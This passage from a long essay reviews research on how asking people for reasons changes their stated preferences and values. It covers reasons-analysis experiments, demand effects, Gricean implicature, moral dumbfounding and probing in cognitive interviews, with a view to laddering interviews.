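About 25 days later, a researcher phoned the women without knowing which of them had analysed their reasons, and reached 40. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it. She also asked how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied. When they chose their posters, they had rated them at least as highly as the other women rated theirs, so the difference must have developed afterwards.

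Wilson and colleagues conclude that the women's original tastes returned and made them regret their choices. If so, the regret should be concentrated among women who switched to a humorous poster. These women were the least satisfied (an average of −0.45, where zero is the average for everyone), but only six of them answered the phone. Women who analysed their reasons and still chose art were also less satisfied than those who chose art without doing so (−0.10 against 0.23), which the theory does not explain. Perhaps some of them switched from one painting to the other, or writing down a poster's faults made them easier to notice on the bedroom wall.

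Humorous posters may also become less appealing whoever chooses them, since a joke is rarely as funny after three weeks. The study can't rule this out, because only one woman in the comparison group chose a humorous poster. When the researchers phoned, they could instead have asked the women to rate all five posters again, which would have shown directly whether their old preferences had come back.

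### What the critics dispute

Newell and Shanks doubt the usual interpretation of the jam study. They point out that the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had just written. The students may have expected the experimenters to check for consistency and made sure the two agreed.

This would be harder to argue about the posters. Wilson and colleagues told the women that they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter threw the sheets in the bin. The women put their ratings in a covered box and chose a rolled-up poster while alone in the room. Even so, the attitude expressed in a woman's reasons had an average correlation of 0.93 with her ratings. She might still have wanted to be consistent for her own sake, but she had little reason to try to look consistent to the experimenter.

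Newell and Shanks also conclude from the close match that the students knew the immediate basis of their ratings. I think this is right, and it complicates the idea of an operative reason, because a person can make a reason operative by giving it. If a woman marks down the Monet because she has just written that haystacks are boring, boredom with haystacks is an operative reason for her new rating, though it wasn't one for her earlier reaction.

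Another objection is that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their preferences, so they may have been explaining a blurred memory. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts. Newell and Shanks say that five people are too few to prove anything. But fading memory can't explain the poster results, because the posters were in front of the women while they wrote.

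Newell and Shanks also describe an experiment by the psychologist Nalini Ambady that controlled for delay. People watched short clips of teachers and rated how effective they were. One group rated the teachers at once, another counted backwards in nines while watching, a third spent a minute listing reasons before rating, and a fourth just sat for a minute before rating. The group that listed reasons was much less accurate than the other three, which were about equal, so the drop in accuracy came from listing reasons rather than from the delay.

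More broadly, they object to explaining such results by appeal to the unconscious. The experiments show that people can reach different preferences with and without analysis, but this doesn't require a hidden true preference that analysis obscures. People may form a preference only when asked, and draw on different considerations each time. On either view, an interviewer has a problem, because the attitude a respondent explains may no longer be the one she arrived with.

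They add that very few studies show that giving reasons makes choices objectively worse, rather than less like other people's. Predictions can provide a firmer standard, because the result of a match doesn't depend on what experts think. In *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, Halberstadt and Wilson (2008) consider research on both predictions and preferences. They conclude that people are right to trust their intuitions in some circumstances but not others, partly because intuitions can contain prejudice and irrelevant information.

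The jam and poster studies were both small, and direct replications of them are hard to find. Ambady's result makes it more likely that the effect is real, but 0.55 and 0.11 are not reliable estimates of its size.

### Asking about a relationship four times

The closest experiment to a why-chain is Wilson and Kraft's *Why Do I Love Thee?* (1993), in which people repeatedly analysed, over a period of weeks, why they felt as they did about a dating relationship. According to Wilson and colleagues, four sessions changed attitudes about as much as one.

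The effect didn't keep growing, which is partly reassuring for interviewers. But most of the change may therefore follow the first "why?", before an interviewer has any reason to be careful. Perhaps people worked out an explanation in the first session and mostly reused it in the others.

A ladder of why-questions may not change attitudes in the same way. Wilson and Kraft asked about the same relationship each time. In a laddering interview, if someone says she loves her boyfriend because he is kind, the next question is why kindness matters to her, and she can't answer it by repeating herself. Each answer brings in new thoughts, any of which might conflict with how she felt at the start. Wilson and Kraft's sessions were also held on separate occasions, while a ladder takes minutes. A later study, *Introspection on Romantic Relation Generates Attitudinal Change* (2013), asked people to list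 and discuss their motives for being in a relationship over three sessions. It had only 24 participants, so it can't show much about what each extra round of questions adds.

Averages can also hide these changes. One person may list her partner's faults and become less satisfied, while another lists her partner's virtues and becomes more satisfied. The group's average could stay the same even though both attitudes changed, and researchers would notice only if they compared each person's ratings before and after giving reasons.

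Relationships provide a useful test because researchers can check later whether the couple stayed together. Schwartz's *The Paradox of Choice* describes research in which people's attitudes to their relationship were a better predictor of whether it would last if they hadn't analysed those attitudes first. People who felt positive after giving reasons were not necessarily still in the relationship six months later.

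Reflecting on feelings may work differently from giving reasons. In *How Do I Love Thee?*, Slatcher and Pennebaker had one partner in each of 86 couples write for three days, either about their deepest thoughts and feelings about the relationship or about their daily activities. Those who wrote about the relationship were more likely to still be dating afterwards. This is consistent with Wilson's finding that people can concentrate on how they feel without disrupting their attitudes, as long as they don't try to explain the feeling. It suggests that asking "how do you feel about it?" has a different effect from asking "why?".

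A change caused by measuring something is called reactivity. In the summary of a grant for this research, listed in the database Grantome, the applicants wrote that "why" questions in other researchers' surveys and experiments can change the answers to later questions.

### Values as truisms

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, argue that values are often like truisms, which are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. Most people agree that they should brush their teeth, for example, but have never had to defend the idea and might struggle if a dentist argued against it. Maio and Olson think that people likewise hold their values sincerely but often have few arguments ready to support them.

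They tested this in three experiments:

- In the first, people analysed their reasons for particular values, and this changed how they rated those values. Maio and Olson had predicted this on the assumption that people who already had good support for a value would not be moved by listing it.
- In the second, some participants received supporting reasons for their values. Analysing reasons changed the ratings only of people who had not received any.
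- In the third, the effect appeared across people who differed in a range of personal characteristics. The new ratings were also worse than the old ones at predicting people's attitudes on related matters, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust how they come across to suit the situation.

People in the first experiment might have had plenty of reasons but recalled an unrepresentative few, as the women may have done with the posters, so it doesn't prove that people lack reasons. The second experiment is better evidence of this, because the researchers controlled whether people had reasons available. However, the supplied reasons may also have persuaded people directly, or given them something to copy out instead of their own thoughts. The second experiment does show that people's values change less under questioning when they have reasons available.

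This is a problem for laddering because, if Maio and Olson are right, interviewers press people hardest to justify the values for which they have the fewest reasons. A respondent may know how much the size of a home matters to her but never have thought about why privacy or family matters. When the interviewer asks, she has to put an answer together on the spot.

A value can be strong and influence a person's choices even if they can't explain why it matters. Ruth could have refused the app out of a strong concern for privacy and still have had no idea why privacy matters. Hume would have expected this if privacy were an ultimate end for her. But trying to justify an ultimate end shouldn't make it more or less important to someone. The changed ratings suggest that at least some of these values were less settled than ultimate ends would be.

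Giving reasons can also strengthen a value. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, drew on inoculation theory, which compares practice in defending a belief to a vaccine. In one experiment, some participants prepared a defence of equality by either developing support for it or countering arguments against it. A message attacking equality then persuaded them less than it did people who had prepared no defence. A respondent who has just explained why equality matters may therefore leave the interview more committed to it, and the interviewer cannot infer from that commitment how long she has held her reasons.

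A change in one value may also affect values that the interviewer didn't ask about. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues found in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* that when one set of values changed, people came to rate compatible values as more important and conflicting ones as less important. If Ruth talks herself into caring more about freedom, she may also answer the next question differently if it is about security.

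Independent repetitions of the truism experiments are also hard to find, and most of the studies that extend them involve Maio. The idea is plausible and the experiments support each other, but some values may be better supported by reasons, as may the values of people who argue about them professionally.

### Distortion or reflection

Suppose Ruth rated the importance of privacy as 6 out of 10 before her friend's questions and 9 after them. The 6 is probably the better guide to why she refused the app, because she hadn't yet arrived at the 9 when she refused. But the 9 may be the better judgement of how much privacy matters. She may have remembered a data breach that she had failed to take seriously, or noticed how many other things she cares about depend on privacy.

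Wilson and colleagues say they are not attacking self-reflection in general. They say people would benefit from examining the reasons behind some reactions, such as fear of public speaking or racial prejudice, even if those reactions changed only temporarily. Few people would call it a distortion if someone stopped disliking a neighbour after finding no good reason for the dislike.

Some philosophers go further and think that people come to know their own attitudes by giving reasons. Bortolotti (2009), in *The epistemic benefits of reason giving*, contrasts Wilson's view with that of Richard Moran. Moran holds that people can speak with authority about an attitude when they have formed or defended it based on what they take to be their best reasons. Ruth would know that she objects to the app because she has considered the case and made up her mind, not because she has looked inward and found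 an objection. Bortolotti accepts the experimental results but argues that giving reasons still has benefits. The Brains Blog's *Authoring choices and constructing the self* extends this to confabulation and suggests that people can author a choice by giving a reason for it, even an invented one.

This account of endorsed reasons is attractive, but it assumes that the person keeps the attitude. If Ruth makes up her mind on Monday and returns to her old view by Friday, her authority on Monday mattered little. So the dispute depends partly on whether people in fact keep these attitudes.

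The most direct evidence would be whether the new attitude lasts. If people had reflected and improved their views, they should keep the new attitude when the reasons are no longer fresh, and should prefer it if shown both ratings. If the question had only drawn their attention to whatever was easy to say, they should drift back to their old attitude. The poster study is indirect evidence of drift. But in the political experiments, a good part of the shift after false feedback was still there a week later, so an attitude can last beyond the conversation that produced it. Maio and Olson's changed ratings would be much more informative if we knew how people rated the same values a month later.

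Later satisfaction is useful for judging things that people have to live with, such as posters, partners and jobs, but less useful for judging values. Someone who concludes that she should give more to charity may be right even if she ends up poorer and no happier.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Wilson's research generally found that the attitudes people express after analysing their reasons are poor predictors of what they do later. But Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, found that thinking about reasons can help people act on values they sincerely hold but often fail to follow. In one experiment, participants either thought about their reasons for valuing equality or were merely reminded of the value, then did a task that tests whether people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Those who had thought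 about their reasons behaved in a more egalitarian way. In another experiment, people who considered their reasons for valuing helpfulness were more helpful afterwards than people who had rated their positive feelings about it.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Wilson and colleagues expect people to act on a new attitude while the reasons are fresh, and the women did choose posters that matched the ratings they had just given. Tests of favouritism between arbitrary groups normally take place in a single laboratory session, so the extra fairness might also have faded within weeks. The subject also matters, because someone who thinks hard about equality will mostly find the arguments for it that people usually hear, and they bear on how she should act. The easiest thing to say about a cat poster may have nothing to do with whether she will enjoy looking at it.

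Behaviour may also depend less on abstract values than laddering implies. In *The Use of Social Values*, a doctoral thesis that Maio supervised, Frost (2006) found that values affected behaviour through the way people applied them in a specific situation, not through the abstract value itself. Frost also notes that values are broad enough for people to use them afterwards to justify decisions they made for other reasons. By this account, a large rise in Ruth's rating of freedom would change her behaviour little unless she came to see loyalty apps as a threat to freedom. Her friend's questions did connect the two, so they may have had more effect than a general discussion of freedom.

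Maio and Olson found that after people listed reasons, their new ratings predicted related attitudes less well only among high self-monitors, the people most inclined to fit what they say to the occasion. This suggests that some of them had looked for reasons that would sound good to somebody else. If listing reasons had only added noise, the ratings should have become less predictive for everybody, and if it had improved people's understanding of their values, the ratings should have become more predictive. The result therefore counts against treating every change as either distortion or reflection.

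## Demand effects and the pressure of being asked again

People who adapt what they say to the situation often learn from the questioner what kind of answer is expected. When Ruth's friend keeps asking why she refused the app, Ruth learns something about the answer her friend hopes for. If that changes what Ruth says, the change is a demand effect.

### Orne's "good subject"

The idea of demand effects comes from Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues participants can use to infer what an experimenter hopes to find. They include campus gossip about the study, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne thought most volunteers want the study to succeed, so they try to work out what it is meant to show and act in a way that supports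 that result.

Orne had been looking for a task that people would refuse to do. In one attempt, the experimenter gave participants about 2,000 sheets, each requiring 224 additions of two numbers, took their watches and said he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and they still carried on for hours. They later explained that they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar. These trials were informal, with three or four people per group, but they suggest that people readily assume a researcher's request has a point.

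A later experiment tested the effect of such cues more carefully. Participants spent four hours alone in a comfortable, well-lit room with water and a sandwich. Some had a red panic button and went through the precautions usual in research on sensory deprivation. Ten others had no button and were told that they were the control group. On 13 of 14 measures, the people with the button differed from the control group in the direction expected from sensory deprivation, although neither group had been deprived. Only six of these differences were significant, even at a lenient threshold of 10%, but the combined result was significant at p = 0.001.

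A demand effect differs from confabulation. To tell whether Ruth's "freedom" is a demand effect, we would need to know what she would have said to a friend who seemed to want a different answer, whereas identifying a confabulation would require knowing where the answer came from and whether she believes it. It could be both, because people don't always notice that they are responding to cues. Orne concluded from long interviews with participants that they were not just consciously complying. A demand effect can also produce a true answer. Ruth might be embarrassed by her real motive, for example, and admit it only because her friend seems sympathetic.

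Orne suspected that cues work best when they hint at a study's purpose without making it obvious, because people who notice what the experimenter wants may respond in the opposite way to be honest. If Ruth's friend asked "Surely it's about freedom?", Ruth might deny it, but a plain "why?" gives her less to resist.

To find out which cues participants had noticed, Orne recommended asking them afterwards what they thought the experiment was about. If they said they didn't know, the experimenter should refuse to accept this and encourage them to guess. Most students would then turn out to have a definite theory. Laddering interviewers treat "I just like it" in much the same way. Both methods have the same weakness, since people pressed for an answer may come up with one they didn't have before. Orne acknowledged that his post-experiment interviews have demand characteristics of their own.

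### What another "why?" implies

Reynolds and Gutman tell interviewers to appear neutral, but even a neutral interviewer gives something away by asking again. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how this kind of implication works. He argued that people interpret each other on the assumption that both are cooperating, and he described four maxims that cooperative speakers follow:

- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
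- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear.

Suppose Ruth says she values privacy and her friend asks why. Cooperative people don't ask for information they already have, so Ruth can infer that her answer was not enough and that there is a deeper one she ought to be able to give. By the maxim of quantity, she should add something new. If she has no idea why privacy matters to her, she should admit it, by the maxim of quality, but her friend seems to assume that she knows.

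Grice noticed that people often deal with this kind of conflict by being vague. Someone who knows only roughly where a friend lives might say "somewhere in the South of France". Naming a value such as freedom or self-esteem may serve the same purpose in a why-chain. The answer sounds informative, and it covers so many possible motives that it is unlikely to be completely wrong. If so, ladders could become more abstract simply because respondents are running out of things they know.

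People also interpret a repeated question differently depending on who asks it. Parents don't conclude that their answers were inadequate when a four-year-old asks "why?" five times. In laddering interviews, the interviewer's opening warning that some questions may seem stupid probably helps, because it gives respondents another explanation for the repetition. But the interviewer stops asking when the respondent reaches a value, so by the second ladder the respondent may have worked out what sort of answer ends the questions.

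People adjust their explanations to suit what they think the questioner studies. In an experiment published in 1999, Ara Norenzayan and Norbert Schwarz asked people to explain a mass murder they had read about. Participants wrote more about the murderer's personality when the questionnaire's letterhead named an institute of personality research, and more about the circumstances when it named an institute of social research. A therapist and a market researcher could therefore get different chains of reasons from the same person even if they asked identical questions.

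### When people change their answers

Some of the clearest evidence about repeated questions comes from children. In a standard test by Jean Piaget, an experimenter shows a child two equal rows of counters and asks whether they have the same number. The experimenter then spreads one row out and asks again. Many young children now say the longer row has more. In 1974, Susan Rose and Marion Blank found that six-year-olds made fewer mistakes when the experimenter asked only once, after moving the counters. Some children apparently took the second question as a sign that their answer should change. Orne made a similar point about adults, writing that even the dullest student who takes a test twice, with some treatment in between, knows that the experimenter expects a change.

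The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson studied what happens when an interviewer openly criticizes a person's answers and asks again. In the test he developed in the 1980s, a person hears a short story and answers 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. However well the person did, the interviewer then says firmly that they made a number of errors and must answer again more accurately. The shift score is the number of answers that change. Gudjonsson designed the test to identify people who might give unreliable answers to the police. Scores vary widely from person to person.

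Shift combines the effect of hearing a question twice with the effect of criticism. Research on witnesses suggests that repetition alone does less harm when the question is open. In 1991, Debra Poole and Lawrence White showed children and adults a staged incident, then asked them each question several times. Repeating open questions had little effect on accuracy, although four-year-olds often changed their answers to yes-or-no questions. Poole and White also asked what a man in the incident did for a living, which nobody could have known. Many guessed, and they sounded more certain as the question was repeated.

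"Why does that matter to you?" is an open question, which is reassuring, but like the question about the man's job, it may be one the person can't answer. A witness who changes an answer also contradicts the earlier one, whereas Ruth only adds "freedom" to "privacy", so she can give way without noticing any conflict. There is also no recording of her motives that could prove her wrong. But people may defend their own values more firmly than their memory of a stranger's story. The research on witnesses therefore shows that people can take a repeated question as pressure, but not how often this happens in a why-chain.

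Repetition may also matter less in surveys. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could ask the same question before and after an experimental treatment without much distorting the treatment's measured effect. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this conclusion rests on only six experiments, all with fairly professional survey respondents.

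### How large demand effects are

Researchers can't remove every cue from a study, but they can add a strong one and see how much people's behaviour changes. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) describes seven online experiments that did this, with about 19,000 participants and 11 common tasks. Some participants read a weak hint that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, of something than they normally would. Others read a strong hint, such as "You will do us a favor if you give more".

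One task was the dictator game, in which a person decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. The table shows the average share people gave.

| | Hint to give less | No hint | Hint to give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hint | 31.8% | 31.3% | 38.2% |
| Strong hint | 25.1% | 28.2% | 43.4% |

Across all tasks, the average gap between people who received opposite hints was 0.13 standard deviations for weak hints and 0.6 for strong ones. In another experiment, people did a task first with no hint and then with a strong one. About 65% changed their behaviour in the direction the researchers had asked for, 30% did not change it, and 5% changed it in the opposite direction.

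Average behavior without any demand effect should lie between the averages for the two opposite hints, but only if each hint is strong enough to outweigh the cues already in the study. De Quidt and colleagues show why with a simple model. A participant's belief about what the researcher wants starts at 0 and can range from −1 (certain the researcher wants less) to 1 (certain the researcher wants more). If the study alone would move the belief to L and a hint alone would move it to T, the two together move it to (L + T)/(1 + LT).

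Suppose the study strongly suggests that the researcher wants generosity (L = 0.6), and a weak hint suggests the opposite (T = −0.4). The result is 0.2/0.76, or about 0.26, so the participant still thinks the researcher wants generosity and still gives more than they otherwise would. The true average would then lie below the averages produced under both hints. A one-sentence hint is probably stronger than the cues in most short surveys, but it may not be stronger than those in an interview where the interviewer has just asked for more after four answers in a row.

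Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less cause for concern. They repeated five political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, and told some participants the hypothesis. One experiment tested whether people are less willing to support an attack on a country if it is a democracy. If participants were trying to help the researchers, describing the country as a democracy should have reduced support more among those who knew the hypothesis. It did not, and knowing the hypothesis did not reliably strengthen the expected result in any of the other experiments.

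Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people an extra 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, the bonus increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points. The bonus made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company. Many people had not taken in the hypothesis. In the first survey, stating it outright raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 14 to 19 percentage points.

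Other recent studies also suggest that demand effects are small. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, studied 236 students and asked 156 of them to "do us a favor" in red text and in recorded instructions, but this barely changed their decisions. Even giving opposite hints to the two groups being compared did not hide or reverse well-known effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports a similar result with 2,254 participants. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design can normally deal with it.

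These findings are reassuring about online experiments, but they don't show that why-chains are free of demand effects. The participants mostly received one hint and were alone with a screen, whereas an interviewer may spend an hour with a respondent and react to every answer. Mummolo and Peterson note that theories of demand effects consider them least likely in automated studies, because participants don't meet the researcher. Even the "laboratory" students in Winichakul and colleagues' study took part online.

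It is also harder for participants to give the researcher the desired result in a survey experiment than in a laddering interview. Survey participants usually see only one version of the material, so they have to guess what the other version says and which answer would produce the difference the researcher wants. A laddering respondent only has to notice that the interviewer wants a deeper reason.

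The two kinds of study also measure different things. Mummolo and Peterson looked at differences between groups, so they would not have detected a demand effect that raised everyone's answers equally. Such an effect doesn't matter much in an experiment, because the difference between groups stays the same. But a laddering study usually has no comparison group, so if every respondent names a grander value than they otherwise would, the researcher records those values as they are.

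Some evidence from face-to-face studies suggests that the setting matters. De Quidt and colleagues compared their dictator game with five earlier laboratory studies, four that varied how anonymous people's choices were and one, in Sierra Leone, that varied whether a white foreigner was present. These changes altered giving by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for the weak hints and 42% for the strong ones. But being watched can make people more generous for reasons unrelated to what a researcher wants.

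### People who keep a judgement without a reason

In laddering, pressure from the interviewer may lead people to give reasons they didn't have. Moral dumbfounding means stubbornly keeping a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, without any reasons to support it. Research on it raises the possibility that pressure instead makes people give up reasons they had.

The original evidence comes from Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*. They interviewed roughly 30 students about stories meant to seem wrong but contain no harm. In the best known, Julie and Mark, who are adult siblings, have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience and feel closer afterwards, and they decide to keep it secret and not do it again. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab eats a piece of a human body donated for research. For comparison,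 the students also discussed whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

An interviewer played devil's advocate and answered each reason with a detail from the story. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer could point out that the siblings used contraception. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) reports that many people eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." The share of students who thought what the siblings did was acceptable rose from 20% at first to only 32% by the end. Students made more unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong", about the siblings than about the stolen drug.

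Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards. On this view, the reasons people gave at the start of the interview never produced the judgement, because it survived when the interviewer ruled them out. The university lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe a later experiment that fits this account. Half of the participants did an attention task during the interview. They were dumbfounded more often than the others, but they made the same judgements and were no easier to persuade. However, distraction may also make it harder for people who have good reasons to put them into words.

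In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt recalled that some people were flustered when they had no reason, but others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that it was just wrong. These calmer people may not have felt that anything was missing. If the wrongness of incest is a foundational reason for them, meaning one they accept without wanting a further reason, "It's just wrong" is a complete answer. Hume's man who hates pain couldn't give a reason for hating it either, and Hume didn't think he was confused.

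### Whether dumbfounded people had reasons after all

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most people condemn the siblings for good reasons, which the interview discourages them from giving. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (an average of 83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that neither they nor those close to them would suffer bad consequences (20). The interviewer in the original study had treated the absence of harm as a fact, but people may never have accepted it.

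In a second study, 28 students went through an interview modelled on the original, and 21 of them disapproved of what the siblings did. They could choose from five listed reasons, such as "Because it could have harmed them emotionally/psychologically", or add their own. The interviewer then went through the siblings' precautions, stated that "no harm has occurred or will occur", and asked for reasons again.

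Nobody who heard this changed their judgement, but the average number of reasons they chose from the list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. At some point, 15 of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so the interview had produced signs of dumbfounding. But when the researchers asked the students what they believed, none of the 21 could accept that there would be no bad consequences.

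The students also gave up reasons that the interviewer had not answered. They dropped "could have harmed" reasons almost as readily as the others, although someone who condemns drunk driving because it could kill people doesn't have to change her mind when a drunk driver gets home safely. Of the ten students who had said that incest breaks a moral rule, seven later said they had no strong reason, although the interviewer had talked only about harm.

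When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, all agreed they should not have dropped their reasons. About a third couldn't explain why they had. Most of the others said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer on the assumption that nobody was harmed. Grice's account would predict this. If an interviewer rejects an answer about harm and asks again, a cooperative person will assume the interviewer no longer wants to hear about harm.

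These explanations could also be demand effects. The students gave them to an interviewer who had just shown them that they had contradicted themselves, and "I felt pressured" is a good excuse for that. The list of reasons may also have prompted students to choose reasons they would not have thought of. But the main result doesn't depend on these explanations. The students had expressed their disbelief before anyone mentioned the inconsistency, so the interviewer had changed what they said far more than what they believed.

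An interviewer therefore can't assume that a person who falls silent has no reasons left. In laddering, the interviewer accepts each answer and asks why it matters, so Ruth might say that the siblings' behaviour threatens trust, then that trust keeps families together, and finally that she values family. If a devil's advocate questioned her instead, she might end up saying that she just knows it's wrong. She could hold the same view for the same reasons in both interviews.

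In their third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over a semester to find those who believed that the siblings' behaviour was harmless and that breaking a moral rule is wrong only if it harms someone. Anyone else who disapproved had a possible reason. According to the *Moral Dumbfounding* lecture notes, only 14 students qualified. Three of them disapproved of the siblings, and only one kept to this judgement in the stubborn, puzzled way that the definition requires. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) also defends an explanation based on people's reasons.

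One objection in the lecture notes is that Royzman and colleagues never tested the original study's prediction that harmless stories would produce more dumbfounding than harmful ones. This is true, but that comparison alone couldn't show whether people lacked reasons. An interviewer who insists that nobody was harmed rules out many more reasons in the siblings' case than in the stolen drug case, so people might fall silent more often about the siblings even if they had reasons in both cases.

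In his doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), Cillian McHugh notes that direct evidence of moral dumbfounding had for years been limited to the single study from 2000. McHugh and colleagues ran new interviews and computer-based versions of the task, and again found people who kept their judgement while admitting that they had no reason or simply repeating that the act was wrong. Whether those who only repeated this were dumbfounded depends on whether "it's wrong" can itself be a reason. In Royzman and colleagues' second study, the interviewer asked six students to elaborate on declarations like this, and all six appealed to a moral rule.

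In 2020, McHugh and colleagues challenged how Royzman's team had decided who had a reason. They argued that people who agree with a reason on a questionnaire may not have based their judgement on it. They therefore counted people as having a reason only if they had also mentioned it unprompted and, in two of the three studies, applied it consistently to other cases. Few people met this standard for reasons about harm, and the researchers again found evidence of dumbfounding among the rest.

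McHugh and colleagues are right that endorsing a reason doesn't mean it influenced the person's judgment. But their standard may be too strict, because a reason can influence someone's judgment in one case and not in another. A person might condemn the siblings for risking harm to their family, yet accept the risk of injury in boxing because the boxers get something worthwhile in return. People may also leave out a reason because it seems too obvious to mention. The two teams therefore disagree partly about what to assume when the evidence is unclear. Royzman and colleagues count any reason people accept, while McHugh and colleagues expect people to show that they use it.

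## Cognitive interviewing: which probes disturb the answer

Survey researchers have run experiments on how follow-up questions affect people's answers. Much of this work concerns cognitive interviewing, a way to test a survey question before using it. A researcher asks a few people the draft question and has them explain how they understood it and how they arrived at an answer.

Suppose a draft survey asks how many times people saw a doctor last year. If one woman counts her dentist and another doesn't, their totals aren't comparable. The researcher couldn't tell this from the numbers alone, but can rewrite the question once interviews reveal it. A cognitive interviewer wants to know what people mean by an answer, while a laddering interviewer wants to know their reasons for it. Both depend on people's reports about their own minds.

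### One question about a value, six ways to ask about it

In the think-aloud method, which survey researchers borrowed from cognitive psychology, people say whatever goes through their minds while they work out an answer. In probing, they answer first, and the interviewer then asks about the answer. The interviewer can probe straight after each answer, while people still remember what they were thinking, but this may affect how they answer the remaining questions. Saving the probes until the end of the questionnaire avoids this but relies more on memory.

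Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, tested a question about a value, which asked how important it is to people that others are judged by their own actions, not their relatives'. The table shows six requests an interviewer could make. The two in quotation marks come from the study, and the others apply common techniques to the same question.

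| Request | Example | What the person has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| thinking aloud | Please say whatever goes through your mind as you answer. | thoughts, as they occur |
| open probe | "Who were you picturing doing the judging?" | something they had in mind |
| yes-or-no probe | "Did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" | agreement or disagreement |
| comprehension probe | What does being judged mean to you here? | a definition |
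| probe about the rating | Why did you choose "extremely important"? | a justification of the rating |
| laddering question | Why does it matter to you that people are judged this way? | a further value |

A man thinking aloud might say that neighbours stopped talking to him after his brother's arrest, and then choose "extremely important". If the interviewer asks why it matters, he might say he believes in fairness. Both answers could be sincere, but he remembered the neighbours before he chose his rating and may not have thought of fairness until the interviewer asked.

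### Why explaining differs from thinking aloud

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed a theory of when people can report their thoughts without changing them. At any moment, a person is attending to a small amount of information. If that information is already in words, saying it aloud adds little. If it is an image, the person has to find words for it, which takes time but shouldn't change the next thought. But explaining requires information the person was not attending to, such as the reason for a step. They have to look for it, and what they find can change what they do next.

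The woman counting her visits to the doctor might think aloud, "the knee in January, then twice for my ear, so three". If the interviewer interrupts to ask why she is counting those visits, she may start to wonder what counts as a doctor, decide that her dentist does, and answer "five". In that case, explaining her count has changed her answer and perhaps improved it.

The education researcher Peter Smagorinsky argued that putting thinking into speech makes it more articulate, and he questioned the evidence that thinking aloud doesn't change it. Ericsson and Simon replied in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), where they contrasted thinking aloud with describing and explaining one's thinking. On their theory, Smagorinsky could be right about people who explain themselves to a listener but wrong about people who merely voice their thoughts.

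In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Robert Best published a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the same task in silence. Thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance (about 0.06 standard deviations), which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent group. Both kinds of reporting tended to slow people down.

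When asking people to explain their answers improves those answers, the change is useful to a teacher but a problem for a survey researcher, who wants to know how people answer when nobody asks them to explain.

There are also exceptions to the average. In an earlier experiment with four tasks, thinking aloud changed people's accuracy in simple addition and in choices between two gambles. The gamble result is more worrying here, because choosing between gambles is closer to expressing a preference than adding is. The reports people gave after the tasks involved substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four.

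The studies in the meta-analysis measured performance on tasks that people can do well or badly, but there is no correct rating for the importance of privacy. If thinking aloud led someone to rate it 8 instead of 6, a measure of accuracy couldn't detect the change. The result supports the theory's account of how thinking aloud works, but it doesn't directly test whether people can think aloud about their values without changing them.

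Thinking aloud also can't reveal what people don't notice. Conrad, Blair and Tracy applied this point to survey testing in *Verbal Reports Are Data!* and warned that researchers who ignore it threaten the validity of their data. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could have talked continuously while comparing the stockings without ever mentioning the stockings' position.

The timing of a probe also matters, because Ericsson and Simon's warning applies to people who explain themselves while they are still working something out. A "why?" that comes after a rating can't change that rating, although it can change the next one. In Wilson's experiments on reasons analysis, people listed their reasons before they rated the jams or posters, which is when explaining should do the most harm under Ericsson and Simon's theory. In a laddering interview, the respondent states the initial preference before the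 why-questions begin, so the questions can't have produced it, but the respondent works out every higher rung while explaining the one below.

### Problems that the interviewer finds and the respondent didn't have

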